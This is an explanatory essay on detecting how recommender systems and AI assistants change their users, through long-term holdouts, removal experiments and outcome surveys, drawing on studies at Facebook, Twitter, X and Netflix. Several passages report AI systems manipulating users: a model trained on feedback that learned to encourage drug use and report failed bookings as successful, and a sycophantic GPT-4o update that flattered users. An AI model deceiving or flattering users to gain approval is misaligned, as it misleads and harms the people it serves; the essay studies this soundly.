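# Detecting AI influence on users through long-term holdouts and outcome surveys

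## Why measure people instead of listing the ways they can be influenced

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on platforms such as Instagram and Pinterest, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT can change what their users believe, want and feel. Researchers can look for such changes by testing the system for behaviour known to influence people, or by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. The first approach requires a list of channels, the routes by which a system affects a person, such as the choice of posts, flattery or the displacement of human contact. The second requires outcomes, which are measured states of the person, such as a belief, a preference, loneliness or life satisfaction.

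An assistant might pass tests for false claims and flattery while its users still see less of their friends. Someone who used to call her mother for a recipe, or ask a colleague for ideas, might now ask the assistant and get a good answer. Because nothing is wrong with any of the answers, testing them would not reveal this change.

Something like this does seem to happen. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. Most were not using ChatGPT mainly for company, since 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations more (a standard deviation measures how much people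 differ on an outcome). In 7.7% of the 14-day group's written comments, people described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect on loneliness is small, and its exact size is somewhat uncertain because 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting for the dropouts.

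Displacement is at least a channel that researchers have suspected since the early internet. Others may not have occurred to anyone yet.

### Why a system can gain from changing its users

Developers train recommenders and many assistants to maximise a numerical reward. When the reward depends on what users do, a system can raise it by serving people better as they are, or by changing them into people who click, approve or return more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the second possibility as a causal path from the system's actions, through the user's state, to the system's reward. For example, the posts a user sees today shift their tastes, which determine what they click tomorrow.

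The path is visible in the mathematics of a current recommender. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write down the ideal objective for keeping a Pinterest user *u*:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ]

Here Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back within a set period after time *t* and 0 otherwise, γ discounts later returns, and E is the average over the histories that the recommender, with settings θ, and the user's own dynamics produce together. A return counts the same whether the user came back because the pictures suit her or because months of recommendations have given her a habit. Pinterest's engineers could not optimise this quantity directly, since returns are rare and late, so they trained on earlier signals that predict them, such as saving an image or exploring a long chain of related ones. They report gains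 in engagement and retention, which don't show whether or how the users themselves changed.

Assistants can have the same kind of objective. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Meta selected some of the training data by the predicted chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It then evaluated new models in seven-day A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on random groups of users. The best model raised engagement depth by 19.4%.

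Training on approval carries a similar risk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up signals from simulated users. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs and to report failed bookings as successful. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the others. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. The study shows what approval training can produce, but it used simulated users and a model that is now two years old, and it does not estimate how common the result is in products. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warn that training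 on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and add that evidence on the size of such effects is limited.

Removing an assistant's incentive to influence users would help, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur by accident. For example, a user might stop calling their mother for recipes because the assistant is good at them, even if it has no incentive to replace those calls.

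### Modelling one channel at a time

The most developed alternative to measuring people is to model a known channel of influence and penalise the system for using it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this for tastes in content in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's tastes at time *t* and each item as lists of numbers, uₜ and *x*, and the item's value to the user is the product uₜᵀx. A platform sees only the items it offered and the ones the user picked, so they train a neural network to infer the user's tastes from that record. An assumed rule turns the inferred tastes into a predicted choice, and they correct the network whenever the real choice differs. Once the network has learned how tastes change, it can simulate how they would change under a recommender that nobody has yet deployed.

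The next step is a baseline, which they call a "safe shift": a course of change that the designer is willing to trust. They try two. In one, tastes stay where they began. In the other, tastes drift as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance between the actual course and the safe one is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

where xₜ is the item the user picked at time *t*. D is large when she values her picks much more than she would have if her tastes had followed the safe course. During training, the recommender then earns credit for items that the user would also have valued under the safe tastes, on top of the usual credit for engagement.

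In simulation this worked. A recommender trained only for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its picks scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial tastes. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by initial tastes rose to 6.21. The simulation was designed so that changing users' tastes would raise engagement, so the size of the improvement should not be assumed to carry over to real platforms. Unlike an experiment on users, the method can be applied before anyone is exposed to the recommender.

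The penalty covers only changes in a user's tastes in content. If a feed leaves a woman's tastes exactly on the safe course but keeps her at home three evenings a week, uₜ equals uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ at every step, D is zero, and the recommender incurs no penalty however lonely she becomes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treat tastes as one part of a wider internal state and do not explicitly model the rest. A developer could add a second model for loneliness and a third for political beliefs, but someone would have to think of each one first, and each would need its own data and baseline. A random feed also takes up evenings, so the random baseline already includes any effect that all feeds share, and the penalty does not count it.

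Even when a form of influence is on the list, measuring how often a model uses it may not predict how much it affects people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 participants and counted how often a model used eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a goal to argue for. Participants' beliefs still did not change significantly more when the model was instructed to use the cues.

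### What a random comparison contains

Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the system, say her weekly hours with friends, and Y(0) for what the same person's outcome would have been without it. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because she either has the system or she does not. Researchers aim instead at the average across the population, the treatment effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

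Comparing users with non-users, or heavy users with light ones, does not give this average, because people choose how much to use a system. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at follow-up spent less time with other people in person. The chatbot may have displaced their friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have turned to the chatbot. The study adjusted for earlier wellbeing and earlier chatbot use, but this cannot rule out the second explanation.

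Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the system's average effect. If a coin toss decides who gets the system, the two groups are on average alike in everything that preceded the toss, including how sociable people would be with the system, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). The mean of the group with the system therefore estimates E[Y(1)] for everybody, and the mean of the other group estimates E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two means estimates the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. This assumes that dropouts do not unbalance the groups and that one group's use does not affect the other. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

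Random assignment has to leave some people without the system. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of different ways of using a chatbot and found that participants socialised less with real people by the end of four weeks. But every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the drop, as the paper notes.

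The argument so far has not mentioned channels, and that is the attraction. Take an assistant that affects weekly hours with friends in three ways, with invented numbers:

| Channel | On the company's list? | Effect on weekly hours with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery that makes friends seem like hard work | Yes | −0.3 |
| Suggestions for things to do together | Yes | +0.2 |
| Answers to questions that used to go to friends | No | −0.9 |
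| All three | | −1.0 |

People without the assistant average 8.0 hours a week and people with it average 7.0. A company that studies only the two listed channels finds a loss of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, and concludes that the problem is minor. Comparing randomly assigned groups shows the full one-hour loss, because people with the assistant are exposed to everything it does, including influences nobody listed. The comparison also detects interactions between channels. Suppose flattery leads people to bring more of their questions to the assistant, which causes a further loss of 0.2 hours, but only when both channels operate. Testing each channel alone would miss this loss, but the group comparison would include it and show a gap of 1.2 hours.

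The drawback is that the gap measures only the total effect, within which channels that pull in opposite directions can partly or wholly cancel. Estimating the effect through a single channel requires either an experiment that changes only that channel or further assumptions. Zhao and colleagues relied on further assumptions. They estimated that more time spent socialising accounted for a change of −0.025 SD in loneliness and, in a separate model, that greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for −0.054 SD. They rightly label this analysis exploratory. Participants were randomly assigned to give up AI but not to socialise more, so the estimate of the total effect is much more reliable than any estimate of how much each channel contributed.

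### Outcomes still need a list, and influence is not always manipulation

A randomised comparison can detect influence without a list of the channels it might take, but only if someone measures the outcome that changes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed to this behaviour. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test in the release process tracked it. OpenAI had also run an A/B test before release, and the results looked good because the test measured how much people liked the model, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

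Outcomes are still easier to list than channels of influence. Every new feature adds channels, whereas the things people would mind losing change slowly, and psychologists already have questionnaires for many of them. A single loneliness scale can pick up the effects of flattery, displacement and channels nobody has named. But a study that measures the wrong outcomes can miss an effect. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, so if they had measured only those two, they would have had no effect to report.

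The other limit is that a treatment effect shows that the system changed people, but not whether it manipulated them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues characterise manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm. A difference in loneliness bears on harm but reveals little about the other three. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people evidence they can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their capacity to weigh it. An assistant that uses good evidence to talk someone out of a false belief about vaccines produces a treatment effect on belief, just as a deceptive one would. A failed attempt at manipulation produces no effect, even though Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt itself as a harm.

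Some changes are also welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that helped this person like them would be making a welcome change, but a penalty on departures from a random feed would discourage it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" and that one has to learn which changes people want in themselves, for which their own approval is an obvious but imperfect guide.

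Researchers have three instruments for measuring this. In a long-term holdout, they withhold a system, a feature or a set of changes from a randomly chosen group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for platforms to run holdouts for 12 months or more. A panel is a fixed group of people who answer the same questions several times, so researchers can track changes in their beliefs, preferences and wellbeing. In a survey of retrospective endorsement, users say afterwards whether the experience, or the change in themselves, was worthwhile.

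## How a long-term holdout is built and what it estimates

Experiments on online platforms usually last between three days and three months, while a long-term holdout can run for years. The range for ordinary experiments comes from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

Running a test for longer often changes little for the metrics that companies track most closely. The workshop's participants thought it rare for an effect to switch from positive to negative, and in 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. In one exception, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that reflect the quality of posts, such as those concerning clickbait. These users were more active than others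 by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The workshop was also concerned with business outcomes such as retention and revenue, so its conclusion doesn't cover loneliness or political beliefs, which may take longer to change.

### Assigning people and keeping them in their group

To build a holdout, a company has to assign each account to a group at random and keep it there across every app and server. It can do this without storing a list of assignments by using a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes how PlanOut, a language Facebook uses to program experiments, assigns users this way. PlanOut joins the user's ID to the names of the experiment and the variable being assigned, then hashes the whole string. For a 0.5% holdout, the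 company can scale the result to a number between 0 and 1 and withhold the feature from every account whose number is below 0.005.

The company hashes the experiment's name along with the user ID because hashing the ID alone would put the same people in every experiment's holdout. Nobody could then separate the effect of one experiment from the effect of another.

Because the same string always gives the same number, the assignment is permanent, and the software can compute it when someone arrives, as *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out. New users therefore enter both groups from the day they sign up. They replace people who leave, and they have the advantage of never having used the withheld feature before they were assigned. A holdout that consists entirely of such people is a never-exposed group. A company can also create one by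 drawing the holdout just before it launches a feature, when even its longest-standing users have not used it. If it draws the holdout later, the members enter with any effects the feature has already had on them.

One weakness of assigning groups by a hash of the account is that someone who opens a second account may land in the other group.

Keeping changes from the holdout is harder than assigning users to it. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* explains that every team has to exclude the holdout from whatever it ships, and that a single team that forgets will contaminate the comparison. People in the holdout may also encounter the changes indirectly, for example through friends who have them (a spillover). Because the holdout misses improvements that everyone else gets, most companies keep it small, typically 1–5% of users according to Spotify, and replace its members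 from time to time. This is fairer to users, but it limits what the holdout can detect. If a company replaces the members every six months, an effect that takes two years to build up will never fully appear.

The company then measures outcomes in both groups. Its logs already contain clicks and viewing hours, but it usually has to ask people about their beliefs and wellbeing.

In the final step, analysts compare people by the group that the hash originally assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. Suppose the people most upset by a ranked feed switch it off. If analysts dropped these people or moved them into the holdout, the ranked group would lose its unhappiest members and the feed would look better than it is. Keeping everyone in their original group avoids this. The comparison then estimates the effect of being assigned to the feed, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat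 effect. It is smaller than the effect of using the feed. If 80% of the assigned group use the feed, nobody in the holdout does, and the groups differ by 0.08 standard deviations on some outcome, the average effect on those who use it is 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10 standard deviations. This calculation is valid only if assignment affects people solely through their use of the feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports both estimates for an experiment with reminder videos, one for everyone assigned to receive them and one for people who saw a video because of their assignment.

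### What the company withholds

The simplest holdout withholds one feature and leaves the rest of the product unchanged. Pinterest ran such an experiment on badging for more than a year, and Sigerson and colleagues report that the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. A single-feature holdout estimates what the feature adds to a product that contains everything else. The estimate also depends on what replaces the feature. When Facebook withholds ads from a feed, other posts take their place, so the holdout compares ads with more posts.

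A company can instead withhold personalisation as a whole, as Twitter did when it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016 and kept a random group of users on a timeline that showed the newest posts first. This comes closer to measuring what a recommender does to people, because the difference between the groups includes every way the ranking affects them. But showing the newest posts first is also a way of choosing posts, and it favours accounts that post often, so the estimate is the effect of personalised ranking compared with newest-first order.

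The third option is for the company to freeze the holdout's version of the product on a certain day and give everyone else each later change. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analyse such a test at Netflix, with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Subscribers who received the updates to the recommender watched 0.37% more hours than those on the frozen version, and played something on 0.21% more days. An earlier model of Netflix viewing suggests that going back to the main type of recommender used ten years ago would cut the number of days on which subscribers play something by 4%. The 0.21% gain from two months of updates is about a twentieth of that.

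This shows how little of a system's influence a recent snapshot can contain. Write z₀ for the version in the snapshot and z₁, z₂ and so on for the versions that follow. The comparison in period *t* estimates

E[ Yₜ(z₁, …, zₜ) − Yₜ(z₀, …, z₀) ]

where Yₜ is a person's outcome after living through the versions in brackets. Both groups experience whatever the snapshot version does to people, so the difference leaves it out. Take again an assistant that costs its users an hour a week with friends, and suppose that 54 minutes of the loss come from the version in the snapshot and six from later updates. The holdout would show a loss of six minutes, and a company that took this for the effect of its assistant would be wrong by a factor of ten.

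The formula also shows that the estimate depends on the whole history of versions. If a company releases a flattering update and withdraws it within days, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, any lasting effect on users stays in the total. Researchers can't tell from the total which update was responsible, and Sigerson and colleagues list isolating individual updates among the problems the industry has not solved. Even a product that nobody is working on can change, since some algorithms keep learning from new data.

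A frozen snapshot is the right design for a company that wants to know whether last year's updates made people lonelier. It cannot show whether the product itself makes people lonely, because that requires a group without the product, or at least without the part under suspicion.

Companies also use the word "holdout" for samples of content. Meta exempts a small sample of posts that break its rules from immediate enforcement, to see what enforcement achieves. This does not by itself create a group of people without enforcement whom researchers could compare with everyone else.

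### Facebook's users without ads

Facebook probably has the longest-running holdout with a published survey of its members. Since 2013, it has assigned 0.5% of its users to see no ads in the newsfeed, which was about 14.5 million of its 2.9 billion users in 2022. It chooses them by hashing the ID that each person receives on joining. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this holdout to study whether newsfeed ads make people value Facebook less. Facebook keeps the group to check that its systems are running as they should, according to a 2024 working-paper version of the study.

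They describe the holdout group's members as people who have never seen ads in their newsfeed, but some may have seen them before the experiment began in 2013. The median respondent in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years when the survey took place in 2022, and so had joined before the experiment. If some members did see ads then, the study partly compares people who see ads with people who stopped seeing them nine years earlier.

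The survey ran for two weeks in 13 countries. Each respondent received one take-it-or-leave-it offer of money to give up Facebook for a month, with the amount chosen at random from nine values ranging from $5 to $100. Facebook told respondents that it would select some of those who accepted and make the offer for real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. If someone would want at least $40 to leave, accepting $20 might force her to choose between a bad deal and backing out, and refusing $50 could lose her a good deal. Facebook emailed real offers to 381 people, of whom 170 accepted and 113 stayed away for the month and collected the money.

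One answer per person reveals only whether that person's price is above or below the offer. To find the median price, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit model, which relates the probability of a refusal to the size of the offer:

Pr(refuse) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x = β₀ + β₁ ln(offer) + β₂ ads + β₃ ln(offer) × ads

Here "ads" is 1 for people who see ads and 0 for people who do not. The median price is the offer that half the group would refuse. The probability is one half when x = 0, so solving x = 0 for the offer gives a median price of exp(−β₀/β₁) for the group without ads and exp(−(β₀ + β₂)/(β₁ + β₃)) for the group with ads.

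The median was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference of about 90 cents is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The 95% confidence interval for the ads median minus the no-ads median runs from −$3.06 to $1.25. The minimum detectable effect is $3.18 a month, which means that a study of this size would detect a true difference that large about 80% of the time.

That is a fairly tight result, at about 10% of the median valuation. But Facebook's average revenue per user worldwide was coincidentally also $3.18 a month at the time, so the study could have missed a cost to the median user almost as large as what Facebook earned from the average user.

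#### Who answered

Facebook selected 9,623,178 users for the survey, and most never saw the invitation:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Selected to receive an invitation | 9,623,178 |
| Saw it | 1,227,191 |
| Started the survey | 108,679 |
| Answered the question on terms and conditions | 63,790 |
| Agreed to the terms | 57,179 |
| Answered the offer | 53,166 |
| Remained after the loss of 83 records | 53,083 |

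Users in the no-ads group completed 3.1% of the survey invitations they were shown, significantly more than the 2.4% in the ads group. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but the people who choose to answer may still differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the answers to match Facebook's users in each country, and got similar results with and without the weights. After weighting, the groups still differed significantly on two of 18 background characteristics, though only slightly. Weights can correct for differences in age or number of friends, but not for differences Facebook has no record of, such as how much people resent advertising.

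People who hate ads might also have left Facebook, in which case the survey would miss them. But median tenure on Facebook differed by only 11 days between the groups, and average tenure was higher in the ads group, the opposite of what one would expect if ads had been driving people away.

The survey also screened people before the offer by asking whether they would stop using Facebook for a month for money at all. Those who refused twice never saw an amount. The people most attached to Facebook are therefore probably under-represented, which would lower both medians. This would bias the comparison between them only if ads changed how many people refuse outright.

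Four of the seven authors were Meta employees with a financial interest in the company, whose business is ads, and one of them led the analysis and the survey's development. A fifth worked at Meta during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from it. Only Meta can reach the people in the holdout, so outsiders can't repeat the survey. The team registered a plan for the survey but departed from it by dropping each person's answer to a second offer, because the first offer seemed to have influenced that answer. It reports no significant difference with both offers included either.

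Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their study estimates the effect of removing ads for one person while everyone else still sees them. If Facebook dropped ads for everybody, product prices and the posts available to show would also change. They add that the result may not hold on other platforms, and that it depends on whether people know how much they would need to be paid to leave Facebook. The experiment also didn't vary the number of ads or the amount of personal data used to target them, so it can't show whether fewer or less targeted ads would be better.

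#### Why equal valuations do not mean that ads changed nothing

The study measured how much people value a month of Facebook. It does not show that nine years of advertising had no effect on them.

The offer measures only how much a person would miss Facebook, and ads can change what people buy or believe without changing that. A man who buys three extra pairs of running shoes a year because of weekly ads might put the same price on Facebook as he would have without the ads, since the price reflects his friends' photos and his local groups. Political ads could likewise persuade someone to distrust a candidate without changing the price that person puts on Facebook.

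Opposite effects can also cancel out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that ads may annoy people but also help them find products they like. The median valuation can stay the same while Facebook becomes more valuable to some people and less valuable to others. People also judge Facebook by their current tastes, which the ads may have shaped. If ads have taught someone to enjoy shopping, she may value a feed full of things to buy, and this will count as a benefit of the ads.

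People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them. This difference was large and highly significant, but the study's valuations did not reflect it.

The researchers didn't use purchases to measure welfare because a person who buys more may have found something useful or may have been talked into something useless. But anyone who wants to detect influence needs to know whether purchases changed before asking whether the change was good. They could use the same holdout to find out, by asking both groups what they had bought and what they believed about the products.

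### Twitter's unranked timeline

Twitter's holdout came closer to measuring the influence of a recommender. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used it in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to study how ranking affected political posts. They report that Twitter left a random 1% of accounts on a timeline of posts from the people they followed, newest first. A further 4% served as the comparison group, with the same ranked timeline as everyone else. Existing accounts entered the experiment when it began in June 2016, and new accounts entered when they were created. By 2020 the holdout included nearly two million daily active accounts. People in the ranked group could switch to the newest posts on the phone apps, although the setting reverted after a period of inactivity. The researchers still counted those who switched as part of the ranked group.

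The outcome was exposure. Huszár and colleagues counted a user as having encountered a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of posts, such as all those by members of one party, they then computed

amplification = (share of the ranked group who encountered at least one ÷ share of the holdout who did) − 1

A value of 0% means that the posts reached both groups equally, and 100% means that ranking doubled their reach.

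The study measured amplification for 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain, at 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

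The amplification of individual politicians had no significant association with party. Ranking can still amplify one party more than another, because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose that two parties have two politicians each, that all four politicians reach the same 100 people in the holdout, and that each reaches 200 in a ranked group of the same size. If the two politicians in one party reach the same 200 people, the party's combined reach has doubled. If the two in the other party each gain a different 100 people, their combined reach has tripled to 300. Every politician has an amplification of 100%, while the parties have 100% and 200%. Whether Twitter's ranking favoured the right therefore depends on whether one cares about the reach of parties or of individual politicians.

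The results for American news were weaker. Ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and it amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left under one set of media-bias ratings. Under another set, the main difference was that it amplified the partisan left less than the other categories. Later data supports the finding about wider reach. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in ranked feeds after Twitter changed hands.

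Huszár and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the design. People in the holdout saw posts that users with ranked timelines had shared, so the ranking reached them indirectly. The researchers' intuition, which they do not prove, is that this made the groups more alike and their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years, partly because of the experiment itself. The holdout removed personalisation only from the home timeline, and its members still got personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. Twitter said the study showed what the ranking amplified, but that finding out why would be much harder.

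For detecting influence on users, though, the study's main limitation is that it measured what people were shown, not what they came to believe. A Canadian with a ranked timeline was more likely to see a post by a Conservative legislator, but the study can't show whether she came to agree with the legislator, became more hostile to the legislator's view, or scrolled past. Half a second on the screen was enough for a post to count as seen. By the summer of 2020, Twitter had kept millions of accounts in two random groups for up to four years. A short survey of both groups, on party preference or on trust in the other side, could have estimated how those years of ranking had affected people's politics.

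Facebook seems to have privately surveyed users in a long-term holdout. Gizmodo lists a paper called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" among the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took to Congress. It also describes slides from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee asked "Is Ranking Good?". According to the slides, ranking increased the time people spent on Facebook but fostered worse friendships. This second-hand account gives no effect sizes, so it is weak evidence about friendships, but it shows that someone at Facebook thought time spent was not enough to judge whether ranking was good.

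## Why taking a system away differs from never having had it

Facebook's ad-free holdout may mix people who never had newsfeed ads with people who lost them. These conditions differ because a system's effects can last after it is removed. Someone who has brought her problems to an assistant for two years and stopped calling her friends does not immediately regain those friendships when she cancels her subscription.

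Three averages keep the conditions apart, all for the same population on the same date:

- N (never exposed) is the average outcome if people have not used the system at any time.
- E (exposed) is the average outcome if they started using it and still do.
- R (removed) is the average outcome if they used it for a while and then lost it.

The system's total influence is E − N. A removal experiment takes the system away from a random group of its users while the others keep it, so it estimates E − R. What persists after removal is R − N, and the total is the sum of the two:

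E − N = (E − R) + (R − N)

Take again the invented assistant that costs its users an hour a week with friends, so that N is 8.0 hours and E is 7.0. What a removal experiment finds depends on what people do once the assistant is gone:

| After removal | R | Removal experiment finds (E − R) | Total influence (E − N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People return to their old habits | 8.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| They recover some of the lost time | 7.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
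| Nothing changes, because their friends have made other plans | 7.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| They lose more time, because the assistant had been arranging the meetings they still had | 6.6 | +0.4 | −1.0 |

If the friends have made other plans by the time the assistant is removed, researchers would report no effect from an assistant that had reduced everyone's time with friends by an hour a week. If the assistant had also been arranging when people met, researchers would even conclude that it helps people see their friends. Time with friends after removal (R) can also rise for a while above what it would have been if people had never had the assistant (N). This could happen if people celebrate a break from their screens by going out, and the experiment would then overstate the loss. So a removal estimate isn't even a safe lower bound on total influence.

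The length of the removal matters too. Suppose the whole hour eventually comes back, but slowly, with half of the remaining loss disappearing every ten weeks. After *t* weeks without the assistant, the experiment finds

E − R = (E − N) × (1 − 2^(−t/10))

which is 13% of the total after two weeks, or eight minutes out of sixty. It is 34% after six weeks and about 84% after six months.

E − R is still useful because it roughly estimates how quitting would affect a current user, but it doesn't measure how the system has affected her.

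### Switching X's feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) probably gives the best evidence that removing a system can fail to reveal its influence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited American users of X, formerly Twitter, through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The feed was either X's algorithmic one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow, or a chronological one of posts from followed accounts. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

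Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested both adding the algorithm and removing it, because random assignment switched some users of each feed to the other.

Switching it on moved an index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the same index by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The raw figures for some of the individual outcomes show the same pattern:

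| At the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

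People who switched to the algorithm ended up similar to those who had used it all along, and people who switched away from it did not change. The data should look like this if R equals E and both differ from N.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain why taking the algorithm away differs from never having had it. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed participants more posts by political activists, more conservative posts and less than half as many posts by news organisations. Participants who were switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after turning the algorithm off.

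They could check part of this directly, because a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts a participant would see on either feed. In the chronological feeds that people would have returned to after seven weeks with the algorithm, conservative accounts' share of the posts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). Removing the algorithm would leave this difference in place, although it concerns what people would see, not what they would think. The evidence is thin, since only 599 participants across all four groups ran the extension at the end.

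#### How people came to their first feed

The researchers did not assign people's starting feeds. X shows the algorithmic feed by default, so users have to choose the chronological one. Those who had chosen it were older and more likely to be white, have a degree and use X for hard news.

The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is still valid for these people, because chance decided which of them switched. The comparison between switching on and switching off is less reliable, because it involves two kinds of user. People who deliberately turn an algorithm off may also react more strongly when it comes back. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each kind of user to match the other on measured characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that this can't rule out differences in traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

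The chronological users were not a never-exposed group either. The ranked timeline was seven years old by then, so many of them had probably used it before turning it off. If it had already permanently changed some of their views, the experiment would understate E − N.

According to Nature's press release, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment didn't test this directly, because no participant switched to the algorithmic feed and then back again. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with different people who switched the other way.

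### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

Persistence would help explain a well-known null result. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one around the 2020 American election. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But over three months, there was no significant change in their political knowledge, their polarisation on issues or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one.

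Participants already had the ranked feed, so this was a removal experiment. Its result is consistent with ranking having had no effect on these attitudes, but also with ranking having changed them in ways that three months without it did not undo.

Persistence may not explain the whole null result, though. Switching X's algorithm on did not change affective polarisation or partisanship either, so there is no sign of an effect on those outcomes that could have persisted after removal. The evidence for persistence comes from views about policies and events in the news.

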